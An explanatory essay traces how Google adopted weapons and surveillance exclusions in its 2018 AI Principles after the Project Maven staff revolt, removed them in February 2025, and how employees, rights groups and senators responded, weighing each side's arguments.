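# The protest over Google's removal of its weapons and surveillance pledge from its AI Principles

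## What did Google promise in 2018, and why?

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. They listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. Google removed that list on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Donald Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) called the change "deeply concerning" because Google had replaced explicit prohibitions with a promise that its products would "align with" human rights, without explaining how. Many Google employees also objected. An earlier staff revolt over a drone contract had led the company to adopt the list.

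### Project Maven and the staff revolt

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. Its drones were recording more video than human analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* broke the news of Google's part in the project in March 2018. According to the article, the software's first job was to find vehicles and other objects in the footage automatically, in as many as 38 categories. It also let the department follow individuals as they came and went from different places. The Pentagon had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

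A Google spokesperson said the company supplied programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". But the Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) pointed out that some drones relied on this kind of analysis to identify human targets for missiles. Even if Google's account was accurate, the software could be an early step towards a killing in which people made every later decision.

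Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin, heard about Maven before most of her colleagues. She told the Internet Health Report (2022) that at a meeting in late 2017, a technical lead said her team would have to help build "air gapped" data centres, cut off from outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. She understood that the eventual system would track everybody in an area in close to real time, and that an analyst would click on a house to see a timeline of its inhabitants' dealings with other people. The spokesperson described a much more limited system that flagged objects in unclassified images, but may have been referring to a pilot, and Nolan to what was to follow. Conger and Cameron noted that Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud product for secret government data at the time, which fits Nolan's account that it was about to build one.

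Most employees learned of the contract in late February 2018, when word of it spread on an internal mailing list. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. An open letter to Pichai followed, which IT-Online (2018) reproduced. It began with the signatories' belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel Project Maven and to draft, publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

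Counts of the signatures differ, mostly because people kept signing. CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project* reported over 3,000, Gizmodo (2018) nearly 4,000 in May, and Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) more than 4,000 by the start of June. The security company Sophos later reported more than 4,500, so "more than 4,000" is a safe figure. Gizmodo has the best evidence on resignations because its reporters spoke to several of the people who were leaving, and it suggests that about a dozen resigned. The Bend Bulletin reported only "a handful", while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens", which the closer reporting does not support.

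The employees who left told Gizmodo that humans, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work, and some thought Google should do no military work at all. They also complained that executives had become less open about contentious decisions and less willing to listen. Google could have replied that if the software was open source, the Pentagon could keep using it whether or not Google took the money. That weakens the claim that leaving Maven would prevent harm, but it doesn't answer people who did not want their employer to take part.

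On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google let the existing 18-month contract, signed in September 2017, run to its end in March 2019 rather than cancel it as the letter had asked. The contract was worth $9 million by one official's account and perhaps $15 million by an internal email, which was little for a company with $110 billion in annual revenue. But a Google official in Washington had expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year, and some executives hoped that it would help Google win JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions. Google dropped out of the JEDI competition in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI Principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

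### The four exclusions

Pichai published those principles on 7 June, six days after Greene's announcement. They set out seven objectives and then list four exclusions (the 2018 exclusions) under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Google still keeps the text online, below a notice of the 2025 update.

The first concerned "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Its second sentence allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if the company itself believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", with suitable safety constraints. This made it a balancing test rather than a ban on the whole category. Human Rights Watch counted "overall harm" among the red lines that disappeared in 2025, but this one had always allowed exceptions.

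The other three ruled out any project that fit their descriptions, whatever its benefits, so whether a project was allowed depended almost entirely on how one read those descriptions.

Google's second exclusion covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or help "directly" to injure them. The word "principal" meant that the ban did not cover systems for which injury was a secondary use. But because of the words "or implementation", it could still cover a tool designed for a harmless purpose if people mainly used it to injure. "Directly" is harder to interpret. Maven's software sorted video, and an analyst and a commander stood between its output and any missile, so a lawyer for the company could call its role indirect. Laura Nolan thought the distinction missed the point. She said a weapon is only "the tip of the spear", and behind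 it lies a great deal of surveillance and analysis, which was the part that interested Google.

The third exclusion read "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It allowed surveillance that met those norms, which Google did not name. The promise was therefore much narrower than press reports often suggest when they shorten it to a promise not to build surveillance technology. It was also narrower than Human Rights Watch's description of it as covering AI whose primary purpose is surveillance. Laura Nolan, who resigned after the clause proved the last straw, thought the only norms were whatever the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wished to do. She somewhat overstates the case, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids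 arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. But a rule that general settles few questions about drone footage or bulk data, so the clause left Google wide discretion.

The fourth exclusion covered any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Because it depended on the technology's purpose, it would not obviously cover a system with a lawful purpose that a customer then used to commit abuses. The words "or implementation", which would have covered such a case, appear only in the weapons clause. "Widely accepted" narrowed the exclusion further, to principles that already had broad agreement.

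Directly below the list, Pichai added that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would continue working with governments and the military in many other areas. He gave five examples: cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He wrote that the company would actively look for more such work. The signatories of the open letter had asked Google to stay out of the business of war. Google instead adopted a rule about weapons and surveillance and planned to keep the armed forces as a customer.

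For technologies with both harmless and harmful uses, the seventh objective named four factors that Google would consider:

- the primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt the technology to a harmful one;
- whether the technology was unique or generally available;
- whether its use would have a significant impact;
- whether Google was providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer, or developing a custom system.

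Pichai did not say how much each factor counted. The last factor presumably meant that Google would scrutinize custom-built systems most and products anyone could buy least. That made more sense in 2018 than it does now, because general-purpose AI models, which are built for many uses rather than one customer's task, can do much of what once required a custom system. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) described the agreement on classified military use of one such model, Gemini.

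Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions. But Google gave no outside body the power to check its compliance, set no penalty for a breach, and published no procedure for employees or people affected by the technology to appeal a decision to take a contract. (The fourth objective mentions appeal, but only as something Google's AI systems should offer people.) The open letter had asked for a policy that Google would never build warfare technology, but the company did not present its list as permanent. A version of Google's *AI Principles* in document form ends with the warning that "this list may evolve" as the company gains experience.

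### DeepMind's separate commitments

Google had made a separate promise when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the terms of the sale ruled out any use of its technology "for military or intelligence purposes". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis that Google had signed such a contract and that the American and Israeli militaries were now buying DeepMind's technology. Hassabis disputed neither statement but denied having compromised. The public knows about the restriction mainly through accounts like these, so its exact wording and duration remain uncertain.

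If Hassabis described it correctly, the term prohibited much more than the 2018 exclusions did, though it applied to a smaller part of the company. The AI Principles would have allowed Google to provide cybersecurity for an army, but the term would have barred it from using anything developed by DeepMind to do so. Such a restriction is workable while a laboratory is somewhat separate from its parent company. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and the combined unit builds Gemini, which Google's cloud business sells.

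DeepMind's other commitment was public. In July 2018, six weeks after Google published the AI Principles, the laboratory and Hassabis both signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) defines these as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. The definition excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge would not have stopped Project Maven, because its drones had human operators. On autonomous weapons, however, the pledge was stricter than Google's weapons clause, because "support" also covers suppliers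 whose products have some other principal purpose. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the day of the announcement. Like the AI Principles, the pledge relied on signatories to police themselves.

### Project Nimbus

The weakness of that arrangement was clear while the 2018 exclusions were still in force. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence establishment. Israeli officials said at the time that the terms barred the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or shutting it off under pressure from a boycott. Google said the contract was for ministries such as finance, health, transport and education using its commercial platform, and was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or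 intelligence services.

Workers who opposed the contract argued that, whatever Google intended it for, cloud and AI services would help Israel watch Palestinians and collect data on them unlawfully. They also argued that a supplier that could not refuse a government body could not keep its technology away from the army. The 2018 text partly supported both sides. Injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose cloud platform, and providing one is the least involved of the three roles Google had listed. But the weapons clause also included the word "implementation", and the surveillance clause covered technologies that "use information" as well as those that gather it. Nobody outside Google had the authority to find out what the Israeli state was doing on Google's servers or to rule on whether it broke the pledge, and settling the dispute would have required both.

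The dispute escalated on 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, when employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. They were working with No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of tech workers and supporters that demands an end to Project Nimbus. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said they had disrupted its offices and kept colleagues from working; the organisers replied that some of those dismissed had taken no part. Google had given way on the Maven contract in 2018, when employees resigned, but this time it kept the Nimbus contract and dismissed the protesters. The sit-ins, however, were more disruptive than the Maven letter and gave the company a ground for dismissal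 that the letter had not.

That same spring, around 200 DeepMind employees, about five per cent of the lab, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military customers, TechSpot reported. Months later, executives had still not addressed their concerns.

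## What did Google change in February 2025, and does its justification hold?

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and its entire 2018 list of "AI applications we will not pursue" with three tenets: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". It kept some of the older ideas in looser wording.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
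| Benefits and risks | Proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks | Proceed where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, apart from a general promise to promote "privacy and security" |
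| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" widely accepted principles |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Redress | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | "Feedback mechanisms" |

Google's 2018 principles already included the balancing test twice, in the first objective and in the exclusion on overall harm. But they also contained three bans that applied whatever the result of the test, and Google removed those bans in 2025.

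The promise of human oversight also replaced a stronger one, which called for human direction. A person can oversee a system without directing what it does. Neither version defines "appropriate", so the current one does not clearly forbid even a lethal autonomous weapon. Google could decide that it was appropriate for an officer to approve a mission and let software choose the targets.

Google's 2025 AI Principles list international law and human rights alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility" as things its oversight should "align with". Google does not explain which should give way when they conflict, as they easily could if the user were an army. In the blog post announcing the change, Google promises more firmly that its work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This comes close to restating the fourth exclusion in positive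 form, but the promise is not in the AI Principles themselves.

### From bans to case-by-case weighing

Suppose an army asks Google to build software that picks out people for a drone to strike. Under the 2018 rules, a reviewer had to ask whether the software's principal purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. If it was, Google had promised to refuse, however good the army's cause. Under the current rules, the reviewer has to weigh the benefits, such as soldiers' lives saved, against risks such as mistaken strikes. The reviewer might still refuse, but Google has not ruled the project out in advance, and two conscientious reviewers could reach opposite decisions.

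The change also makes the rules harder to enforce from outside. Anyone who learned what the drone software was for could have compared it with the weapons clause. To show that Google had misapplied the balancing test, a critic would need to know how the company estimated the benefits and risks, and a military customer may classify much of the evidence. Employees can object that their managers judged badly, but it is much harder for them to show that anyone broke a rule.

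The old bans were far from clear, as the dispute over Project Nimbus showed, but they would clearly have ruled out some projects, such as a missile guidance system.

Case-by-case weighing can allow worthwhile projects that a category ban would exclude, and a careful reviewer may notice harms that no list anticipated. But Google already weighed benefits and risks in 2018 for everything outside the banned categories, so deleting the bans added only the freedom to approve projects inside them. The deletion also removed some protection against Google's bias, since a company that stands to win a large contract is poorly placed to estimate the benefits of its product.

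Google's answer is partly that other rules remain, including product policies and terms of use that prohibit illegal uses, among others. A ban on illegal use restrains governments less than it restrains other customers, because governments write the laws. Demis Hassabis also said that the company had "the right committees" and the right senior people to think through difficult trade-offs. Google's current rules page, *Our AI Principles*, describes a review process for developing models, deploying applications and monitoring them after launch, but it does not explain how Google decides whether to accept a particular military contract.

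The rules still read this way in late 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policies, saved a copy of them in September and had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October. The clauses it quotes on benefits and risks, human oversight and testing match the February 2025 wording.

### The announcement

Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post appeared on the day Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported its quarterly earnings, about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration. The 2018 exclusions were still online on 30 January, shortly before the post, according to an Internet Archive copy cited in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

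The post begins with Google's annual report on responsible AI, then turns to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for dealing with severe risks from its most capable models, and then to the AI Principles. Manyika and Hassabis write that Google is "updating" the principles to focus on the three tenets. They never mention that it is removing anything or that it had ever ruled out weapons. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). A spokesperson also declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck about weapons and surveillance.

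Google maintained that it had long planned the update, according to a summary of WIRED's *Google lifts a ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance*. That is plausible, because six days earlier Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had called in *AI and the future of national security* for American industry and government to work together on national and economic security. But if it is true, Google also had time to explain the change, and haste cannot account for the omission.

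### Widespread AI and shared standards

Manyika and Hassabis gave three reasons for the update. One was that AI had become a general-purpose technology, used by billions of people and nearly "as pervasive as mobile phones". Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* reported an interview that month in which Hassabis added that large language models were no longer in the hands of only a few companies, and that much of the technology was now "commoditized". Two months later he told Perrigo that once a model is open source, anyone in the world can use it for anything.

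If an army can download a nearly equivalent model, Google prevents little harm by withholding its own, which weakens one argument for abstaining. But the 2018 rules already made general availability a factor, and the weapons clause depended on a technology's principal purpose. The clause mainly restricted systems that Google would build or adapt for use as weapons, and the spread of general-purpose AI is not a reason to start building those.

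Hassabis distinguished commoditised technology from "bespoke" work, where he said Google would concentrate on things it was "uniquely suited to". His two arguments therefore support different activities. He can argue that refusing to sell a commodity is futile, or that Google has a duty to do bespoke work that nobody else does as well, but the futility argument does not support custom work on weapons.

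Google draws a similar distinction in the blog post, where it promises to consider whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on general-purpose, widely available technology. Presumably Google will examine bespoke projects more closely, although it doesn't say so in the post. The corresponding factor in 2018 included a third possibility, integrating Google's tools for a customer. The omission is important because integration can make a general-purpose model part of a weapons system without any new research.

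The second reason was that shared frameworks for AI now exist. Manyika and Hassabis mentioned the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, and noted that Google's progress report now follows the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. This is the weakest of the three reasons. NIST's framework gives organisations a method for identifying and managing risks but lets them decide which risks are acceptable, so a company can follow it while building a weapon. Even *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, a sympathetic article in a newsletter from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledged that "no widely accepted global framework governs uses of AI in combat". If anything, the lack of outside rules on weapons was a reason for Google to keep its own.

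Hassabis also told Axios (2025) that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement seemed very difficult to reach. The United States and Britain had just declined to sign a statement on AI safety at a summit in Paris.

### The national security argument

The third reason was geopolitical. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should create AI that "supports national security". Hassabis told Axios that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was especially able to.

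His examples were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks made with AI. Both are important, but neither required Google to remove its ban on weapons. The 2018 text listed cybersecurity first among the kinds of military work Google would continue, and tools for detecting pathogens or developing vaccines are hard to describe as technology whose principal purpose is to injure people.

A better argument starts from weapons themselves. Armies increasingly depend on AI, and a few companies employ many of the people who can build the best systems. Democracies usually allow those companies to refuse military work, while an authoritarian government can put much more pressure on its companies. If the leading companies in democracies all refuse, their armies will have to use worse technology or buy from suppliers who may be less careful, and an enemy may be more tempted to attack. A country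 resisting an invasion has to injure the invading soldiers. Anyone who believes that country has a just cause needs to explain why Google should supply it with email but not targeting software, particularly if better software would mean fewer civilians killed by mistake.

Google's *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026), a paper written for defence officials, adds some evidence of the threat. Google's security researchers found that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were targeting makers of drones and other new military technology, and that groups linked to China carried out the most espionage against defence companies. The 2018 rules would have allowed much of what Google offers in response, such as secure data centres and protection against hackers. But Google also promises to speed up "time-to-decision" for units near the fighting, which could have breached the weapons clause, depending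 on what those units are deciding. A company that wants this business has an obvious reason to prefer a more flexible rule.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, defended the change more bluntly, telling an audience largely of veterans that he was "very glad" about it, according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, which reposted a TechCrunch report. Ng could not understand how an American company could refuse to help soldiers risking their lives for the country. He expected AI drones to "completely revolutionize the battlefield" and thought American safety depended on competing technologically with China. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, has also urged Washington to buy AI drones, though his company White Stork may eventually sell them.

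Ng is right that citizens owe something to the people who fight for them, but not every company has to meet that obligation by helping to build weapons. A company can also support soldiers with medicine, logistics or cyber defence. The Pentagon wasn't short of suppliers either. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* pointed out that Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir had moved into military AI while Google stayed out, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had dropped their own restrictions on defence work in 2024. Google might still offer better technology or keep prices down. But by February 2025 its refusal would not have left democracies defenceless, so the argument that they need capable suppliers was weaker for Google than for the industry as a whole.

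The argument also justifies a smaller change than the one Google made. Google could have allowed weapons work for democratic governments and kept its other exclusions, but the 2025 principles do not mention democracies or limit which governments Google may supply. The need to defend democracies does little to explain why Google deleted its promise to avoid surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Manyika and Hassabis wanted democracies to lead because of their respect for freedom and human rights, which should have made that promise easy to keep.

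Hassabis also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, while noting that some countries were building them. He and DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge against such weapons. Google's new principles did not include a ban on them, though a ban limited to these weapons would have been compatible with nearly everything else he said and would have left Google free to supply weapons under human control.

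Google cited global competition as a reason to relax the rules, but in the same week that Hassabis defended the change, he also told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. These views are compatible if he thinks one company's restraint only lets its rivals take the lead. But Google could then have offered to restore the exclusions if its competitors accepted similar ones, and the blog post makes no such offer.

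It does not mention money either. In *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team who helped organise the Maven protests, told Olson that Google had been under intense pressure for years to win military contracts. A commercial motive doesn't make the security argument false, but it helps to explain why the change went further than that argument required. Walker was still using the argument in April 2026. According to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), he told employees who opposed a classified Pentagon agreement that engaging with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

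### Had Google's principles changed?

Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed". By April he had gone further, telling Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", though he had just said that Google had "updated things" because the world had become more dangerous. He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that the commitment to international law and human rights was "all still in there".

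The claim about values may well be true, since someone can keep the same values and decide to act differently in a more dangerous world, but outsiders cannot check what executives intend. Hassabis is also right that Google has weighed benefits against risks since 2018, and that the principles still include the phrase about international law and human rights.

His claim about the principles is much harder to defend. In 2018 Google promised not to build certain things even if it believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Describing the balancing test as the fundamental part leaves out the clauses that limited it, which are the ones Google deleted. His assurance that "we're the same people who we were yesterday" does not replace them. Written limits are useful partly because executives leave, and those who stay may judge differently when a large contract or a powerful government is involved.

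Google still presents the two versions as one. In *Staying Ahead of the Shadows*, it tells defence officials that it was the first company to issue responsible AI principles, in 2018, but the principles it lists are the three tenets from 2025.

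## Who objected, and how strong were their arguments?

### The reaction inside Google

Google's employees objected on a much smaller scale in February 2025 than in 2018. Some posted jokes on Memegen, the company's internal message board. *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025) described three that were among the top-voted the day after the announcement. In one, Sundar Pichai searched Google for "how to become weapons contractor?" In another, a comedy actor in Nazi uniform asked, "Are we the baddies?" The third showed a television character wondering why Google would drop its red line on weapons, then seeing reports of its work with the Pentagon and concluding, "Oh, that's why." Only a handful of Google's more than 180,000 employees shared these posts, and Langley noted that some of the others may support defence work. The votes suggest that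 the jokes had a wider audience, though its size is unknown.

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, published its *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) on the day of the change. The union's president, Google software engineer Parul Koul, called it "deeply concerning" that the company had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public". Koul said employees had long felt that Google "should not be in the business of war", a phrase from the 2018 open letter.

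A week later, No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025) went much further. The campaign called Google's commitment to ethical work "toothless PR" and urged employees to "organize a mass response". It linked the new principles to Google's decision that same week to cut back its diversity programmes. According to the campaign, Fiona Cicconi, the head of personnel, had told staff that the cuts would protect government contracts from "risk". If so, Google was changing at least one policy to suit government customers, but Cicconi's message concerned diversity, and the campaign inferred the same motive for the new principles.

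No petition or walkout comparable to those of earlier years seems to have followed in February or March. Radiance Weekly's *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionise*, summarising a Financial Times report from late April, says five DeepMind employees resigned in two months. They objected both to Google's involvement with Israel and to its reversal on AI for defence, so it is unclear how many would have left over the AI Principles alone. In the same period, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union, according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025). They too were mainly trying to stop sales to a particular customer.

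The 2025 protest may have been quieter partly because employees had only a rewritten web page to object to, whereas in 2018 they had a contract they could ask Google to cancel. Google had also dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins in 2024. No Tech for Apartheid took the dismissals as proof that organising worked, because it had frightened the executives, but the dismissals must also have discouraged some employees from protesting again.

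Former employees spoke more freely. Tracy Pizzo Frey had spent five years putting the 2018 principles into practice at Google's cloud business. "The last bastion is gone," she wrote on Bluesky, adding that Google had "stood alone" in how clearly it said what it would not build, VentureBeat reported. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quoted Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, as saying the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". The article presented this as a consequence of removing the "harm" clause, but that clause had always allowed exceptions, and the weapons clause was the one that ruled out such work.

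### What the critics asked for

Some critics wanted Google to restore the pledge. In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), its researcher Matt Mahmoudi said Google "must urgently reverse" the changes and promise not to develop or sell systems that could enable serious human rights violations. Among American digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) urged Google to reverse course, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) asked it to honour its earlier commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind employees seeking union recognition were still asking for the pledge in May 2026.

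No Tech for Apartheid demanded an end to Project Nimbus and did not ask Google to restore the pledge. Google had signed the Nimbus contract and kept it while the pledge was in force, so restoring the pledge would not have met the group's demand.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights made a milder request in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). It found Google's wish to stay competitive "understandable", but asked the company to justify the change and explain in detail how it would comply with human rights and humanitarian law.

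Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, also wanted an explanation. In a letter to Pichai dated 19 February, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they put seven questions and asked for written answers by 7 March:

- why Google had removed the limits on weapons and certain surveillance;
- whether it was developing or had deployed any AI that "could be considered a weapon";
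- whether it had any AI that could be used for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms;
- whether it had any that was likely to cause overall harm;
- how it would uphold its new promise of human oversight and due diligence;
- how it would test and monitor its systems;
- whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any development that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

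The second question was the most useful, because a truthful answer would have told the public something new. The third was easier to evade, because Google was unlikely to admit violating international norms and could deny it without describing any project. In the last question, the senators asked for consultation on projects that broke the old rules rather than for Google to refuse them, which was less than Amnesty asked for. It is unclear whether Google answered. The senators could not compel a reply, because the letter was only a request and their party was then in the minority.

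The senators quoted all four exclusions accurately, but some other critics did not. EFF said Google had ruled out "surveillance", omitting the condition that it violate accepted norms. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* omitted the same condition and described a ban on AI "where the primary purpose is surveillance". That wording would have exempted products with another main purpose, while the actual clause could cover them. Human Rights Watch also wrote that Google had promised not to develop AI "for use in weapons", but those words were Pichai's description of the company's work at the time. The actual promise, in the weapons clause, was more qualified.

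EFF and EPIC treated phrases about democracies and national security from Google's blog post as the replacement for the list, although those phrases do not appear in the new AI Principles. None of these mistakes undermines the complaint that Google had removed real prohibitions. But anyone who relied on the looser descriptions would expect more from a restored pledge than the 2018 text provided.

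### Precedent and a race to the bottom

Mahmoudi called the change a "dangerous precedent", and Human Rights Watch expected it to lead to "a race to the bottom", an argument familiar from other industries. A company that turns down profitable work loses money to one that accepts it, so each relaxes its standards to keep up, and all end up with lower standards than most would have chosen.

This is hard to apply to Google, which was joining a race that its rivals had started. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, acknowledged that other AI developers had dropped similar policies the year before. Amazon and Microsoft had already signed the kind of military deals that Google had stayed out of. Pizzo Frey's phrase "the last bastion" also implies that Google's rivals had moved first.

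Still, the last company to hold out can matter more than its market share suggests. While Google kept its pledge, employees elsewhere could point to a large, successful company that had one. Google kept the pledge for more than six years and was worth about $2.3 trillion when it dropped it, by EFF's figure, so the restriction had not ruined the business. According to VentureBeat, many other companies looked to Google for guidance on responsible AI, and some of them presumably had not yet settled their own rules on military work. The critics therefore had good reason to regret the loss of this example, but less evidence that it would lead Google's largest competitors to lower their standards any further.

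### Civilian deaths and accountability

Human Rights Watch argued that armies using AI may rely on incomplete or faulty data and flawed calculations, which increases the danger to civilians. It also argued that such tools make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Stop Killer Robots cited Lavender and Habsora, two systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza to support targeting decisions, and said their use had "devastating humanitarian results". Mahmoudi worried about software meant "to speed up the decision to kill", and about drones for semi-automated signature strikes, in which an army attacks people based on patterns in their behaviour rather than their identity.

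The NYU Stern centre based its objection on humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The centre doubted that current AI models, which are complex, unreliable and dependent on their data, could meet either requirement.

Suppose a program marks a man as a fighter because his phone was often near a fighter's phone, and an officer approves a strike on him after a short look at the screen. If the man turns out to be a civilian, the officer can say the program was usually right, and the developer can say the officer made the decision. The data that would settle the matter is probably classified. A commander is still legally responsible for the attack, but investigators would struggle to show that anyone had been reckless.

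Defenders of military AI can reply that people misidentify targets too. The groups' statements did not address the more important question of whether an army kills more civilians with the software than without it. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* also argued that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away", since armies will adopt it anyway. The Israeli systems are weak evidence about Google in particular. The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* noted that it was unclear whether Israeli forces had bought commercial technology for choosing targets or written their own.

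But the number of wrongful strikes also depends on how many strikes an army carries out, which is why Mahmoudi's point about speed matters. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong person but lets an army carry out four times as many strikes, the number of wrongful strikes doubles, and a company could still truthfully advertise the software as more accurate. EFF added that it is "of little comfort" to people killed by mistake that a democracy killed them, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks selling only to democracies removes the problem.

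This is a good argument for strict limits on targeting software, including tests that count total deaths as well as error rates. It does not by itself justify refusing all weapons work permanently, because a system might eventually pass those tests. People who would still refuse, as some of the Maven protesters would have, object to taking part in killing as well as to mistakes.

### What employees lost

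Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not tell how far Google had followed its 2018 principles, but said workers "were at least able to cite them" when they challenged a project. Computer Weekly reported that employees had cited the principles when they challenged Project Nimbus, fearing how Israel would use the technology against Palestinians.

Google kept the contract anyway, which weakens the objection, since the principles failed to stop the most disputed project of their time. But they did sometimes affect its decisions, and Google named them as a reason for leaving the JEDI competition in 2018. They also helped individual employees. If an engineer says that a project breaks company policy, a manager has to explain why it does not, whereas an engineer who says only that the project is wrong is easier to dismiss as bringing politics to work. The new promise to "align with" human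 rights gives employees much less to cite. The loss was modest, and the critics described it accurately.

Koul objected to how Google made the decision. Companies do not normally ask their staff which customers to serve, and Koul could not show that most employees agreed with the union, so a consultation might have gone against it. The best evidence of the "long-standing employee sentiment" was a letter that some 4,000 employees had signed seven years earlier, and the workforce had changed a great deal since then.

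Google had more reason than most companies to consult people before removing the pledge, because it had promised in 2018 to approach the subject with "a commitment to internal and external engagement". No Tech for Apartheid said that executives had granted the exclusions as "specific concessions" to the workers who protested against Maven. Such concessions are not a contract, so Google was legally free to withdraw them. But people who gave up a protest partly because of a promise can reasonably expect to hear from the company before it takes the promise back.

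No Tech for Apartheid also considered military work a workplace issue, because it changes what employees' labour is used for. The campaign feared that Google would move from selling armies its ordinary products to building them custom AI, which would involve its engineers more directly. That is a stronger reason to consult the engineers who would do the work than to consult all 180,000 employees, and it would also justify letting individuals decline such projects.

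### Voluntary pledges and binding law

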